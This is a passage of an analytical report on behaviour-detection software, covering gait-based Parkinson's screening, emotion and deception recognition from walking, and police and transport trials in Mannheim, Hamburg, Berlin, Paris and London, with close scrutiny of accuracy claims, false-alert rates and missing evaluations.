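Studies of screening, which means telling patients from healthy people, are smaller. Chu, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *A deep learning-based silhouette gait detection framework for fall risk classification*, filmed 29 patients and 11 healthy people of similar age with smartphones. Their network, which used silhouettes rather than keypoints, correctly identified 96.6 per cent of patients and 92.2 per cent of healthy people. But 16 of the 29 patients were men, compared with two of the 11 healthy people, so the network could have gained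 some of its accuracy by recognising men's outlines. With only 11 healthy people, misclassifying one more would lower the 92.2 per cent figure by at least nine percentage points.

Reported accuracy in this field tends to be highest in the smallest studies. *AI Video Analysis in Parkinson’s Disease*, a systematic review from 2025, lists several studies that applied OpenPose to video. One with 14 patients and 16 controls reached up to 99.4 per cent accuracy, and another with 34 patients and 36 controls reached 95.8 per cent. A third, with 68 patients and 48 controls, correctly identified 84.6 per cent of patients and 89.6 per cent of controls, or about 87 per cent of participants overall. Three studies can't establish a trend, but a network trained on few people can easily learn chance features of the participants. *A novel multimodal AI framework for early diagnosis of idiopathic Parkinson’s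 disease* cites a still larger skeleton study, of 102 patients and 46 healthy people, with an accuracy of only 67.7 per cent. That study seems to have graded the severity of the walking problem, which is harder than detecting the disease, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

Even an accurate screening system for Parkinson's would mislead outside a clinic, because most people in public do not have the disease. Suppose a camera system with the accuracy that Chu and colleagues report checked 10,000 older people, 100 of whom had Parkinson's. It would correctly flag about 97 of them and wrongly flag about 770 of the others, so only about one in nine people flagged would have the disease.

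Developers don't need a clinic to train a system that screens for Parkinson's disease from the way people walk. *Parkinson’s disease screening using a fusion of gait point cloud and silhouette* describes a classifier trained on walking videos found online, showing 144 people with the disease and 150 without it. An expert checked the labels. The cases in videos chosen because they show a typical Parkinsonian walk are probably more obvious than those a doctor would see in early diagnosis.

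Evidence on falls is thinner. Chu and colleagues also trained their network to recognise people at risk of falling. It correctly classified 98 per cent of the low-risk group but only 68 per cent of the high-risk group. They counted anyone who reported a fall in the past year as high-risk, so the result shows how well the network recognised people who had already fallen. Care homes need to know whether it can predict future falls, which this result does not establish.

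Research on mental illness mostly shows differences between groups. *Gait in depression*, a 2025 review, reports that depressed older people walk more slowly than healthy ones, with shorter and more variable strides. Cognitive decline, which often accompanies depression, also affects walking, and the review leaves open whether gait can distinguish the two. *Markerless Video-Based Gait Analysis for Motor Phenotyping in Individuals with Schizophrenia* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares smartphone videos of 100 people with schizophrenia and 35 healthy people. Drugs for schizophrenia can also change how people move, so differences between the groups may come from the treatment as well as the illness. Depression, Parkinson's, old age and a sore foot can all slow a person's walk, so an observer can't identify the cause from slowness alone.

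### Emotion

Research on emotion in walking began with human observers. In a 1987 experiment described in *Emotion Recognition From Gait Analyses* (2020), ten women watched five people walk in ways that expressed sadness, anger, happiness or pride, and identified the emotions at a rate better than chance. They described angry walks as heavy-footed and sad ones as having less arm swing.

Randhavane, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2019), in *Identifying Emotions from Walking Using Affective and Deep Features*, automated the recognition of emotion from walking. They filmed 24 volunteers on a university campus and suggested that they imagine feeling an emotion and walk accordingly. They added motion-capture recordings from existing collections, for a total of 1,384 walks. Their system combined patterns that a neural network learned from the skeletons with measurements from psychology, such as stride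 length, head tilt and hand speed. It classified walks as happy, sad, angry or neutral with 80 per cent accuracy.

The team labelled each walk using ratings from 688 people recruited online, who saw the walkers either with their faces hidden or as plain moving figures. At least ten people rated each walk, and it counted as sad if its average rating for "sad" passed a threshold. The accuracy figure therefore measures how often the software agreed with the raters, not whether it detected what the walkers felt or the emotions they were imagining. If the raters thought a tired but content man looked sad, "sad" would count as the correct answer.

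Two other choices probably raised the score. The team excluded from training any walk that observers rated highly on more than one emotion, which removed some of the most ambiguous cases. It also split the walks between training and testing at random, so the same person could appear in both. *Emotion Recognition from Skeleton Data* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) summarises an older experiment with five people, in which accuracy fell from 92 to 85 per cent when researchers tested on a person missing from training.

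Published scores have risen since 2019, but the labels have changed little. Most later work uses E-Gait, which contains 2,177 walks that ten people labelled by majority vote. Lu and colleagues list E-Gait results of up to 93.5 per cent. In *Single-Stream Multi-Feature Fusion with Temporal Robustness for Gait Emotion Recognition*, Lyu, Quan and colleagues (2026) reached 89.9 per cent after first training their network on ordinary actions from NTU RGB+D.

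E-Gait is also very unbalanced. In the larger of its two parts, 1,048 of 1,835 walks are labelled with one emotion, so a program that always chose that emotion would score 57 per cent. Only 79 are labelled neutral. Lyu and colleagues tested on a tenth of the data, which leaves about eight neutral walks, and their network did badly on those when trained on the larger part alone. Adding the smaller part gave more even results. On the street, neutral is presumably the most common state, and mistaking it for anger or sadness would be the most common error.

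A few collections try to capture real feelings. For EMOGAIT, researchers showed 60 students emotional film clips and filmed them walking afterwards, and Lu and colleagues list accuracies above 90 per cent on it. Films probably get closer to real emotion than imagination does, but a sad film doesn't make every viewer sad, so a clip's intended emotion is only a rough guide to what the student felt. Most of the collections that Lu and colleagues compare feature students or actors performing set scenarios in laboratories, and one team told its actors to walk as if in a dark, dangerous room.

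Critics of emotion recognition object to inferring inner states from outward signs. In 2019 the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues reviewed the evidence on faces and concluded that people express the same emotion differently depending on culture and situation, and that similar facial movements can express different emotions. Inferring emotion from walking has the same problem. In a study of 16 people summarised by Lu and colleagues, participants walked fastest when they were happy or angry. Body movement mainly shows arousal, or how activated a person is, which doesn't distinguish joy from rage. And even if sad people reliably walk slowly, a slow walker may not be sad, because people walk slowly for many other reasons.

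One defence of emotion recognition rests on the psychologist Paul Ekman's theory that a few basic emotions are biologically built in and recognisable in every culture. If so, their outward signs should be fairly consistent. Lu and colleagues describe the theory as influential but increasingly disputed. Randhavane and colleagues more modestly chose to predict how an emotion looks to others, because a camera can't ask people how they feel, and people sometimes misjudge their own emotions or can't put them into words. People also respond to how others appear to feel, and it is sensible for a robot to step aside for someone who looks angry, even if that person is only in a hurry.

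Software that agrees with observers is enough for the robot, but a shop or an employer that wants to know what someone actually feels (a use the EU's AI Act largely bans at work) also needs the observers to be right. The 2019 experiment did not check the observers' judgements against the walkers' own accounts. Self-reports are imperfect, but comparing them with the observers' and the software's judgements would show how far the three diverge. MEBED, a collection that Lu and colleagues describe, could be used for such a test, because its performers labelled their own emotions and outside observers labelled the same recordings. However, it has only eight performers, all amateur actors seated on stools.

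### Deception

The same group also tried to detect deception. In *The Liar's Walk*, Randhavane, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2019) recruited 162 people, with an average age of 20, on a university campus. Each walked to a chair, picked up an object, traded it to a person in a hoodie for a package, and walked back. In the "natural" version, the object was a collection of computer science papers on the chair. In the "deceptive" version, it was a large roll of money under the chair, the person in the hoodie had the hood up and wore sunglasses, and the experimenter stressed that nobody in the lobby should notice.

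The team expanded its recordings to 2,224 walks by mirroring and time-shifting them. Its classifier labelled about 88 per cent of the walks correctly, and 85 per cent when tested on people who were not in the training data. Always answering "deceptive" would have scored 55 per cent. People in the deceptive version looked around more and put their hands in their pockets more often.

The classifier learned to separate the two versions of the task, even for new people. But the versions differed in more than secrecy. One group carried papers and the other a roll of money, which changes how people hold their arms. The team also labelled walks by the instructions given, so all four walks by a person in the deceptive group counted as deceptive, even the first, before they had picked anything up. The participants told no lies. They were obeying an experimenter while trying not to attract attention,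 and a shy person who feels watched might well walk the same way.

Randhavane and colleagues call their results preliminary. They note that the stakes in their experiment were low and that no single cue reveals deception, and they warn that other evidence should be considered before anyone labels a walker deceptive. Lu and colleagues' 2025 survey covers depression, autism and "abnormal behaviour" as applications of emotion research, but has no section on deception. If the software were 85 per cent accurate at an airport, with errors spread evenly, it would flag 15 of every 100 honest travellers as deceptive.

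### People who move differently

Many of these studies left out the people the software is most likely to misread. Aramrat and colleagues excluded anyone who used a wheelchair or walking aid or needed help to walk. Chu and colleagues excluded anyone who needed an assistive device or had a history of stroke or a severe bone or muscle disorder. In their emotion study, Randhavane and colleagues assumed natural walking without a suitcase or phone, and the deception study left age, culture and disability to future work. These limits are reasonable for a first experiment, but they mean that the accuracy figures don't apply to a person on crutches.

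Few studies test accuracy separately for different groups of people. Aramrat and colleagues found similar accuracy in Thailand and India, but their software made more errors when judging the age of people over 65 and the sex of men. In both cases, it did worse on the group with fewer examples. Loose clothes, such as men's skirts, also made the keypoints jitter, so a system could work less well for people who wear them.

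Movement-analysis software needs separate testing on children, because researchers have built most emotion datasets from adults. *Markerless gait analysis for children and adolescents with juvenile idiopathic arthritis* describes such a test for a medical use, comparing the software's joint angles with those from a laboratory camera system for 108 young people, some with arthritis and some without. A school that installed behaviour detection would need similar evidence for its own pupils.

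Some errors are predictable from how the classifiers learn. Emotion studies describe a sad walk as slow, with short steps, little arm swing and a slumped back. Lange and colleagues found that Parkinson's patients make smaller and slower movements before treatment than after it, so emotion software would probably label many untreated patients as sad. Studies collected by Lu and colleagues found that autistic children also move differently, with more variable joint angles, a less symmetrical gait and broader, more irregular movements.

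Some software that looks for "abnormal" behaviour learns from examples of ordinary movement and scores each new skeleton sequence by how far it differs from them. It needs no examples of crime, which is useful when footage of real incidents is scarce. But someone with cerebral palsy may get a high score every time they cross a public square. The software would be working as designed, because the movement is unusual, but it would be a mistake to treat unusual movement as a sign of danger.

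Inference from movement can harm people whether it is right or wrong. A system that correctly detects early Parkinson's may reveal the illness to an employer or insurer before the person has told their family, and one that wrongly detects deception may get an innocent traveller searched. Better accuracy reduces false suspicion but exposes more private information, so a supplier that promises improved software is addressing only one of the two harms. A disabled person can suffer both at once, when software correctly detects a limp and a guard treats the alert as a reason to stop them.

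## Police trials of behaviour detection in Germany

Mannheim has been testing behaviour detection since December 2018, longer than any other German city, and Hamburg and Berlin have followed. A police force needs to know how many alerts from a real square are worth an officer's time and how many fights the software misses, but the Mannheim police have published neither figure. Laboratory tests don't provide these figures because they use clips that researchers chose and labelled.

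### Why Mannheim wanted the software

From 2001 to 2007, police in Mannheim watched crime hotspots on camera, without software to analyse the pictures, and sent patrols when they saw trouble. Patrols took two and a half minutes on average to arrive. According to Fraunhofer IOSB, which develops the current software, crime at the hotspots fell so far that the police lost the legal grounds for filming and had to switch the cameras off. Crime later rose again. At the end of 2017, the state of Baden-Württemberg changed its police law to allow automatic analysis, and Mannheim's new project began a year later. The city and state planned to spend about 1.6 million euros on it over five years, including half a million on the institute's work.

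The developers argue that nobody can follow dozens of cameras with full attention for hours, while software doesn't tire and could direct officers to the few scenes that matter, leaving the decision to them. The Mannheim police relieve their observers every two hours, as Kurz reports in *10.000 Filme für ein Hallelujah* (2026), a critical commentary on the German digital-rights site netzpolitik.org. In 2007 two youths badly beat a retired headmaster in the Munich underground. Markus Müller of Fraunhofer had this attack in mind and imagined cameras bringing the police there within two minutes, according to AlgorithmWatch's *In Mannheim, an automated system reports hugs to the police*.

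Any fall in crime is hard to credit to the software, because crime in the city had fallen before without it. Between 2001 and 2007, it fell while the city used only cameras and human observers. AlgorithmWatch notes that crime at the hotspots also fell between 2015 and 2017, before the new project started.

### Staged fights and real hugs

The trial began on one stretch of a shopping street, which software had been analysing since April 2019, according to an official reply published by FragDenStaat (2019), a German freedom-of-information site. The project was in its first development stage, and the authorities did not yet have fully working software.

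The police acted out incidents to make up for the lack of real training footage. A salesman at a bicycle shop told AlgorithmWatch that in 2019 he saw plainclothes officers climb out of police vans and start fighting in front of the new cameras. In 2020 the police filmed 136 scripted scenes. They also sent Fraunhofer footage of real people, including a man slapping a woman's behind, which Müller called "a very distinctive movement".

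According to Müller, early versions flagged so many movements that officers switched the feature off. Later the software reported hugs as strangling. The two look similar as skeletons, since in both one person's arms close around another's upper body and the figures overlap, which makes poses harder to estimate. Müller replied that police should take a look because a hug can be unwanted, for example when a stranger grabs someone from behind. That is a reasonable argument for keeping an officer in charge of the decision, but it also makes the error rate hard to define, because a wrongly labelled hug can then count as a useful alert.

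### What the ministry told parliament

In November 2023, near the end of the project's planned five years, state parliament members from the conservative CDU asked what it had achieved. Landtag von Baden-Württemberg's *Projekt „Intelligente Videoüberwachung“ in Mannheim kurz vor dem Abschluss* (2023) contains the interior ministry's reply, which is more candid than most publicity about the project.

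The ministry wrote that the software was producing alerts, but that the developers used them only to improve the system. Human observers still had to spot incidents, as with ordinary cameras. Nobody kept a standardised log of the alerts, so the ministry could not say how many had matched a real incident. The software was not ready for the market, and the police had no experience of relying on it in live operation. In the same reply, the ministry called the results of the overall system very reliable and robust. It may have been relying on Fraunhofer's internal tests, but it gave no figure, and by its own account it could not have based one on the street alerts.

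The figures in the reply count incidents that human observers spotted on screens, so they don't measure how well the behaviour-detection software works. Observers spotted 552 incidents relevant to the police in 2023 up to 31 October, compared with 686 in the whole of 2022. Patrols went out immediately in 334 of the 552 cases. They dealt with 185 suspected crimes, 22 minor offences and 127 other situations, such as drunk or helpless people and medical emergencies.

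The police could have used those incidents to test the software. For every assault that observers saw on a camera linked to it, they could have checked whether the software had also raised an alert. This would have given a detection rate on real incidents, measured against human observers. The rate would not have counted fights that both missed, but it would have been far better evidence than an adjective describing the software's performance. The police could not do this check afterwards without a record of the alerts.

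State law lets the software search only for behaviour that suggests a crime, and the ministry later explained that this excludes somebody who has collapsed and is lying on the ground. The 127 other situations, more than a third of the immediate interventions in 2023, were therefore largely the kind that observers notice but the software does not look for.

### A monitor that stays dark

The ministry extended the project by three years, to November 2026, because five years had not been enough to make the software marketable. By the end of February 2025 the police had linked 40 cameras to the software, according to Landtag von Baden-Württemberg's *Stand der Umsetzung des intelligenten Videoschutzes* (2025), another ministry reply. They were also testing a "black monitor" beside their ordinary screens, which shows the picture only when the software detects behaviour that might concern the police.

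City officials hope that such a monitor will protect privacy by letting the police watch people less, but this argument depends on how reliable the software is. If officers worked with the black monitor alone, they would not see a fight that the software missed, or know they had missed it. They would also miss a person who had collapsed, unless the state widened the law, which the ministry was considering. Running both kinds of screen at once is the right way to find out how much the black monitor misses. The ministry reported "continuing positive" development and expected more reliable predictions from a model trained partly on 3D figures, but again gave no rates. Two months later, in Landtag von Baden-Württemberg's *Rechtsgrundlagen und möglicher Reformbedarf der Videoüberwachung* (2025), it called the results promising but said the software was still not ready for the market. By then the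 project was also studying whether the software could detect knives and guns.

By October 2025 the software was analysing footage from 46 of Mannheim's 70 cameras. *Hier wird die Überwachung getestet, die so viele Städte wollen* (Schwarzbeck, 2025, netzpolitik.org) lists the activities the Mannheim police said it should recognise. They include punches, kicks, shoves and strangleholds, but also standing, running, cycling, staggering, dancing, sitting, carrying something and hugging someone. The police said they needed the ordinary activities to tell them apart from the relevant ones. That is sensible engineering, but it means the software also classifies the movements of people who never trigger an alert. When the software raises an alert, a sound plays in the control room and a window opens next to the live picture, showing the scene inside a yellow rectangle.

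In August 2026 Kurz, citing the local newspaper *Mannheimer Morgen*, reported that the number of staged scenes had grown to 2,000 and that the police planned 10,000. By then, 59 of the 72 cameras had been linked. The newspaper mentioned 17 patterns of activity, two more than other accounts, and the police declined to tell Kurz which patterns these were or which would cause an alert.

Acted scenes give the network examples of rare movements, filmed by the right cameras, without waiting for somebody to get hurt. Kurz doubts, with good reason, that they resemble real brawls closely enough. The officers follow a script, know they are on camera and take care not to injure one another. They are also trained adults, while real fights involve drunk people, teenagers and bystanders who get in the way. Acted anger caused a similar problem in the experiments on emotion. The scenes would be most misleading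 if the developers also used them for testing, because the software could do well on more scenes acted by the same police force and still fail to detect real fights.

Most of the public evidence of success comes from single cases. One officer told the *Mannheimer Morgen* that the software had detected a worrying situation even though a bush hid much of it. Nearly eight years into the trial, Kurz asked the police how well the software generally works when the view is obstructed and how many alerts it raised in 2025, but got no answer to either question.

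### Expansion before evaluation

In May 2026, without waiting for an evaluation, the Greens and the CDU agreed a programme for governing Baden-Württemberg that extends the Mannheim system to two more cities, as Schwarzbeck (2026) reports in *Kameras sollen prüfen, wer und wie brav du bist*. The cameras are also to recognise objects and faces, which no German police force had yet combined with behaviour detection. Other cities want to take part. A council paper from the city of Karlsruhe (Stadt Karlsruhe) quotes the agreement in support of more cameras there and notes that only 17.7 per cent of street crimes are solved. The Mannheim police already have a contractual right to give unlimited copies of the software to every state police force in Germany.

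Kurz's *Jetzt noch mehr Verhaltensscanner-Kameras* (2026) reports that on 24 November 2026 the trial was still running, in its eighth year, with no published results and no independent evaluation, and that the police could not name a single crime the software had solved or prevented. Kurz is a critic of the project, but the police could easily publicise a confirmed case, so the lack of one is some evidence against the software's usefulness. It isn't proof, because for most of those years observers were watching the same squares and the police used the alerts only for development, so the software had few chances to notice anything first.

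The ministry has promised a conclusive evaluation, with academic involvement, at the beginning of 2027. Fraunhofer has kept changing the software, so a detection rate from 2023 would not describe the version now running. The evaluators could get a meaningful result by keeping one version unchanged for several months and logging every alert, while observers who cannot see the alerts record every incident. Mannheim has had observers working alongside the software from the start, so this would require discipline more than new equipment. If the alerts from earlier years remain unlogged, the evaluators will have little evidence except staged scenes and individual accounts.

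### Eleven incidents on Hansaplatz

Police in Hamburg tested whether software trained on Mannheim's cameras would work in another city. After three months of preparation, they connected four existing cameras on Hansaplatz to the software for three months and gave it no additional training. This was a demanding test. Gait recognition systems, for example, lose most of their accuracy on unfamiliar footage.

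The software identified eleven incidents relevant to the police. Aussiedlerbote's *Police want to expand intelligent video surveillance*, which reproduces a German Press Agency report, describes the most serious, in which one person apparently kicked another in the head. The square was busy, but only the software alerted the police. The city's interior authority concluded that the added value of early detection "can be considered a given" and planned a two-year follow-up. Interior senator Andy Grote said the police could now notice dangerous situations very early and intervene at once.

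That kick is the best single piece of evidence for these systems, because it shows that software trained elsewhere can detect a real assault in a crowd even when no witness reports it. The eleven incidents also show that the software was still of some use in a new city. Its accuracy can't be judged from the report, which gives neither the total number of alerts nor the number of fights on the square that the software missed. The police may have these numbers, but an outsider can't tell whether the eleven came out of 15 alerts or 1,500.

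With so few incidents, even a perfect score would have been weak evidence of the software's reliability. If there had been exactly eleven, software that catches 76 per cent of incidents would still have caught them all about one time in twenty (0.76¹¹ ≈ 0.05). The trial ran four cameras for three months, which was long enough to find out whether the system works at all but too short to measure how often it detects incidents.

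In the follow-up, the software has been running on Hamburg's cameras since September 2025, and the city had planned to test it until September 2026. Kurz remarks that the Hamburg police are evaluating the system themselves. Because they also decided on the follow-up, publishing the counts is all the more important.

### The underground's zero per cent

In a second Hamburg trial, the city-owned underground operator, Hochbahn, tested behaviour detection at two stations, Barmbek and Baumwall, from late 2025 to early 2026. It fitted three new cameras side by side and looked for five events: a person on the tracks, a person lying down, too many people on a platform, nobody on a platform, and a physical fight. When the software detected one, it notified the control centre, where staff checked the scene. Figures published from the trial later turned out to be unreliable.

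In April 2026, after the opposition Left party had asked about the trial, the city government reported that the software had recognised overcrowded and empty platforms 100 per cent of the time, with 0 per cent false alarms. When members of the transport committee asked about these figures in October, Jan Krampe, a Hochbahn manager, explained that the zeros were partly measurements of time rather than percentages, such as how long the software recognised that a platform was empty. The government had also left out the number of cases, so it was unclear how many events the 100 per cent figures were based on.

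The published figures left out fight detection, which needs skeleton tracking. Counting people on a platform is the easy part of the trial and hardly needs it. A senior transport official told the committee that there was no final report on the first phase. Hochbahn nevertheless plans to start at a third station, Landungsbrücken, early in 2027. Kurz found most of this in the committee's verbatim record, which suggests that public knowledge of such trials depends heavily on someone asking the right question in a meeting.

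### How many alerts would be false

As with gait searches of a crowd, most alerts can be false even when the error rate is low. In a hypothetical example, 20,000 people cross a square in a day and five fights break out. Software that detects 90 per cent of fights and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of passers-by would raise about 20 false alerts (20,000 × 0.001) and four or five true ones (5 × 0.9), so fewer than one alert in five would be real.

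The share changes quickly with the assumptions. All the rows below use the same imaginary crowd and the same 90 per cent detection rate.

| Fights a day | Passers-by wrongly flagged | False alerts a day | True alerts a day | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.01% | 2 | 4.5 | 69% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 20 | 4.5 | 18% |
| 5 | 1% | 200 | 4.5 | 2% |
| 1 | 0.1% | 20 | 0.9 | 4% |

Five fights a day is a lot for one square. In 2023, Mannheim's observers noticed fewer than two relevant incidents of any kind a day across all their cameras, and there were eleven at Hansaplatz in three months. The last row of the table is probably more realistic, and there only about one alert in 23 is real.

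Twenty false alerts a day may be manageable. An officer can dismiss a clip of two friends hugging within seconds, and looking at 25 clips a day is far less work than watching 70 screens. On these numbers, the developers' argument about attention is sound. It would fail if a control room covered ten squares with 200 false alerts a day each, because an alert would then arrive roughly every 40 seconds, day and night. Ethan Ace of IPVM, a firm that tests surveillance products, similarly warned AlgorithmWatch that officers could face an overwhelming number of alerts. The person in the clip may notice nothing if the officer dismisses it, but a false alert affects them directly if the officer sends a patrol as a precaution.

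As with watchlist searches, the number of false alerts also depends on whether the error rate applies to each person or each judgement. The example allows one mistake per person, but software that follows people across a square judges each of them repeatedly. If everyone stayed in view for a minute and the software scored them every two seconds, it would make 600,000 judgements a day, and an error rate of 0.1 per cent per judgement would produce 600 false alerts. The true number would be lower because, in practice, a system would merge repeated alerts about the same scene.

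According to an older press report that Kurz quotes, the Mannheim police had false alarms every day and wanted to improve a daily error rate that was "still in the low double digits". Kurz reads this as a percentage, but it could also be the number of false alerts a day. If 10 to 20 per cent of alerts were false, the software would be much better than the one in the example, with about one false alert a day alongside four or five true ones. If there were 10 to 20 false alerts a day, the result would be similar to the example.

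### Berlin starts without a list

Berlin's trial is the newest, and the city could still design it to answer these questions. The state changed its police law in December 2025 to allow behaviour detection, while forbidding automatic police measures and biometric identification. At a committee hearing, the politicians responsible disagreed about what the trial is for (Abgeordnetenhaus von Berlin, *Wortprotokoll InnSichO 19/73*, 2026). Interior senator Iris Spranger said that its sole focus was whether the technology can help recognise dangerous situations early. Burkard Dregger of the CDU, which governed with Spranger's SPD at the time, said that the question was no longer whether to use the technology, only how.

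Dregger illustrated the city's hopes with a demonstration in Stuttgart, where the system had spotted a man who drew a large machete and ran through a crowd, and guided officers already on the square to him. They disarmed him within 60 seconds. The ministry in Baden-Württemberg had written in December 2023 that Stuttgart's police cameras used no intelligent software, so the scene probably showed what such a system could do, not a result from daily use. Vasili Franco of the Greens worried that the cameras would help the police direct their patrols without making anyone safer, and that the police could then argue that they need cameras everywhere. Dregger's expectation could be tested with a record of alerts and response times, and Franco's by comparing crime on the filmed squares with crime in similar places that have no such software.

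Berlin's first site is Kottbusser Tor, a traffic circle around an underground station, known for drug dealing. The interior department planned to have the system ready there by August 2026 and at a second site, Warschauer Brücke, by the end of the year (Senatsverwaltung für Inneres und Sport, *Beantwortung der Berichtsbitte aus der 91. Sitzung des Hauptausschusses vom 19.11.2025*, 2026). Alexanderplatz and Görlitzer Park are also planned sites. The department estimated technical costs of about 4.6 million euros up to 2030. In a separate project, software is due to monitor the surroundings of three public buildings, including the Jewish Museum, from December 2026. The city wants this to relieve the overstretched officers who guard such buildings.

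About 30 cameras began running intermittently at Kottbusser Tor on 6 October, two months behind schedule, and the system went into continuous use on 28 October. Schwarzbeck (2026), in *Was man zum Verhaltensscanner in Berlin wissen sollte*, contrasts it with the system in Mannheim, where the police have a list of about 15 categories of behaviour that their software tells apart. Berlin has no such list, so nobody outside knows which movements cause an alert. Without a definition of the events sought, the police also can't count false alarms, which are alerts raised when no such event happened.

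The police can also act on an alert more easily at Kottbusser Tor than in most places, because it lies in a zone where weapons and knives are banned and officers may check people without a specific reason. Schwarzbeck observes that an officer at the screen doesn't have to see a crime before sending a patrol. People also tend to trust a computer's output, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. If officers searched most of the people the software flagged, some searches would turn up drugs or knives regardless of what had triggered the alert, and the software would appear to work. To find out whether it did, the police would have to compare the results of those searches with those of searches that officers started on their own.

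The three parties negotiating to form Berlin's next government, the Left, the Greens and the SPD, had agreed to evaluate the city's video surveillance in 2028, with police involvement, but had not settled what should happen to the cameras before then. The Left wanted to remove them, the SPD was expected to defend them, and the Greens had not declared a position. The commentary *Rot-Rot-Grün muss KI-Kameras stoppen* (Schwarzbeck, 2026) called for the parties to dismantle the system completely.

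Schwarzbeck also spent an evening on the square just after the system went live, and described it in *Kreisverkehr der Kontrolle* (2026). A man in a wheelchair was selling tablets out of a rucksack. A young woman reached for them, another man shoved her by the shoulder, and she tried to fend off his arm. Soon afterwards, officers in stab vests came out of the nearby police station and walked towards them, then turned aside, got into a van and drove away. The scuffle may have been outside the cameras' view or too badly lit, the software may have detected it but scored it as harmless, or an officer may have looked at the alert and decided not to act. These explanations have different implications for how well the system works, and distinguishing them would require a log of what the software flagged that evening.

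## Reports from stations, shops, workplaces, schools and pools

The French law that allowed software to analyse footage of crowds at the 2024 Olympics also required the software to record every alert. Operators could therefore count false alarms during a large public trial, and the committee that evaluated the trial published the counts. Police in Mannheim and Hamburg have not published such counts. Evidence from other places is patchier, and includes internal papers from a London underground station, press reports about shops and schools, and suppliers' own claims.

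### The Paris Olympics

A French law passed in May 2023 let police, transport companies and town councils run detection software on security cameras at large sporting and cultural events until March 2025. The Comité d'évaluation, which included members of parliament, outside experts and representatives of the operators, reported the results in *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (2025). The Paris police, the railway company SNCF and the Paris transport company RATP used software from Wintics, and the town of Cannes used a product from Videtics. At its widest, the trial covered about 800 cameras, 70 places and 30 events, and it cost about 886,000 euros.

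A decree limited the software to eight events: abandoned objects, weapons, movement in the wrong direction, entry into a forbidden zone, a person on the ground after a fall, sudden crowd movement, overcrowding and fire. Operators drew zones on each camera's picture and set thresholds, such as more than five people per square metre. The software outlined people and objects and raised an alert when they met the conditions. None of this requires keypoints, and the committee wrote that the software did not analyse behaviour or emotion and could not identify anyone. The trial therefore provides good evidence about automatic alerts in a control room, but little about how well pose estimation works.

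| Event sought | Operator and period | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry into a forbidden zone | RATP, Olympics | 1,222 | 324 | 21% |
| Entry into a forbidden zone | SNCF, six events | 660 | 233 | 26% |
| Overcrowding | RATP, Olympics | 305 | 41 | 12% |
| Overcrowding | Paris police, Paralympics | 359 | 42 | 10% |
| Wrong direction | Paris police, Paralympics | 21 | 0 | 0% |
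| Abandoned object | RATP, Olympics | 42 | 151 | 78% |
| Abandoned object | SNCF, six events | 206 | 423 | 67% |
| Fire | Paris police, Paralympics | 4 | 3 | 43% |
| Crowd movement | Paris police, Paralympics | 2 | 0 | 0% |

Correct alerts were often useless. For example, a maintenance worker on the tracks counted as a correct detection of a person in a forbidden zone. During the Olympics, RATP staff passed only 14 of their 1,569 correct alerts to the security control room. Including false alerts, they passed on about one in 150.

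Abandoned objects were even harder to detect reliably. SNCF received 270 abandoned-object alerts during the Olympics, and 168 were false, most of them caused by station furniture, puddles or reflections. Cleaning equipment caused another 81, and SNCF considered the remaining 21 relevant. The software cannot identify anyone, but it sometimes mistook people who were sitting or standing still, particularly homeless people, for abandoned objects.

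The zeros in the table are less impressive than they look, because operators could avoid false alerts by making the software less sensitive. RATP set the speed threshold for crowd-movement alerts so high that it received none during the Olympics. SNCF's claim that more than 80 per cent of its 989 Olympic alerts were correct is also doubtful. Given its figures for objects and overcrowding, SNCF would need at least 685 correct alerts about forbidden zones during the Games alone for the claim to be true, but it counted only 660 across all six events.

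The software did worst on the events closest to what pose estimation is meant to recognise. In tests by the Paris police, it confused people who had fallen with any object of similar size, so the police did not use that function live. The software in Cannes mistook the pavement for a person on the ground and reported guns when people stretched out an arm or scratched their nose. Keypoints might have prevented the confusion with the pavement, but they would not have shown whether somebody had fallen or chosen to lie down.

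Cannes had the heaviest load of alerts. During the film festival in May 2024, 17 cameras produced 37,194 alerts in 13 days, or about two a minute, day and night, for one officer per shift. Officers dealt with 25,639 of them, and none led to anyone going to the scene. Better settings and camera choices reduced the load at later events. Only one alert, at the Christmas market, sent Cannes police to check something in person, and it concerned a blunt sword won at a fairground stall.

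Across the whole trial, the software prompted very few interventions. SNCF counted seven, including one for a person on the tracks in the Eurostar area of the Gare du Nord, and the Paris police counted one. RATP told the committee that its alerts had led to 62 operational interventions, but the committee says that staff passed on 62 cases for further checks and only a few led to an intervention. The Games were an unusual test because police and volunteers were already almost everywhere. The software was most useful at Vaires-sur-Marne, the rowing venue, where cameras covered a large uninhabited area with no permanent patrols.

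No operator systematically measured what the software missed. The committee had asked for staff to act out incidents and for samples of footage to be checked, but only some operators did any checking, and only occasionally. The trial therefore gives a fair idea of what share of alerts were false, but almost no idea of what share of real events went undetected.

The law required operators to tell the public about the trial, and they largely complied, but most people found out little about it. Operators put up posters at stations and venues, but many were so small that committee members often walked past without noticing them. During the Olympics, 32 people viewed SNCF's web page about the trial and nobody asked to see their data. In a survey of 1,005 people that December, 61 per cent had heard of the trial but only about one in five said they knew exactly what it was.

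The trial continued after the Games. Dumortier (2026), in *Les libertés à l'épreuve des JO*, notes that members of parliament and the evaluation committee both found that the software had not contributed significantly to security at the Games. The Sénat, the upper house of the French parliament, judged the results too limited to justify either keeping the system or dropping it. By 2026 the trial was due to end in December 2027, and the government proposed extending it to December 2030 in an amendment published by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house. Amirshahi, Arrighi and colleagues, from the Green group in that house, wanted to keep the earlier date and argued that no evaluation had convincingly shown that the system worked.

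So far, the trial's duration has expanded more than its functions. SNCF and RATP had planned 2024 tests of software that re-identifies people by clothing colour and general shape, but cancelled them because the new law did not allow them. Cannes police would like to add searches for number plates and vehicle colours.

### Willesden Green

Transport for London (TfL), which runs the London Underground, tried a longer list of alerts at one station, Willesden Green, a local station with many passengers and few staff. From October 2022 to September 2023, it ran software supplied through Virgin Media O2 on the station's existing cameras. The software raised more than 44,000 alerts. *Smart Stations*, TfL's internal end-of-trial review, gives the counts for most of them.

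| What the software looked for | Alerts |
|---|---|
| Fare evasion | over 26,000 |
| Entry to a closed platform or through a platform-end gate | just over 7,000 |
| Prams (counted only) | 4,276 |
| Standing over the yellow line for more than 30 seconds | 2,194 |
| Sitting on a bench for more than 10 minutes | 1,953 |
| Unfolded bicycles and e-scooters | 644 |
| Arms raised | 66 |
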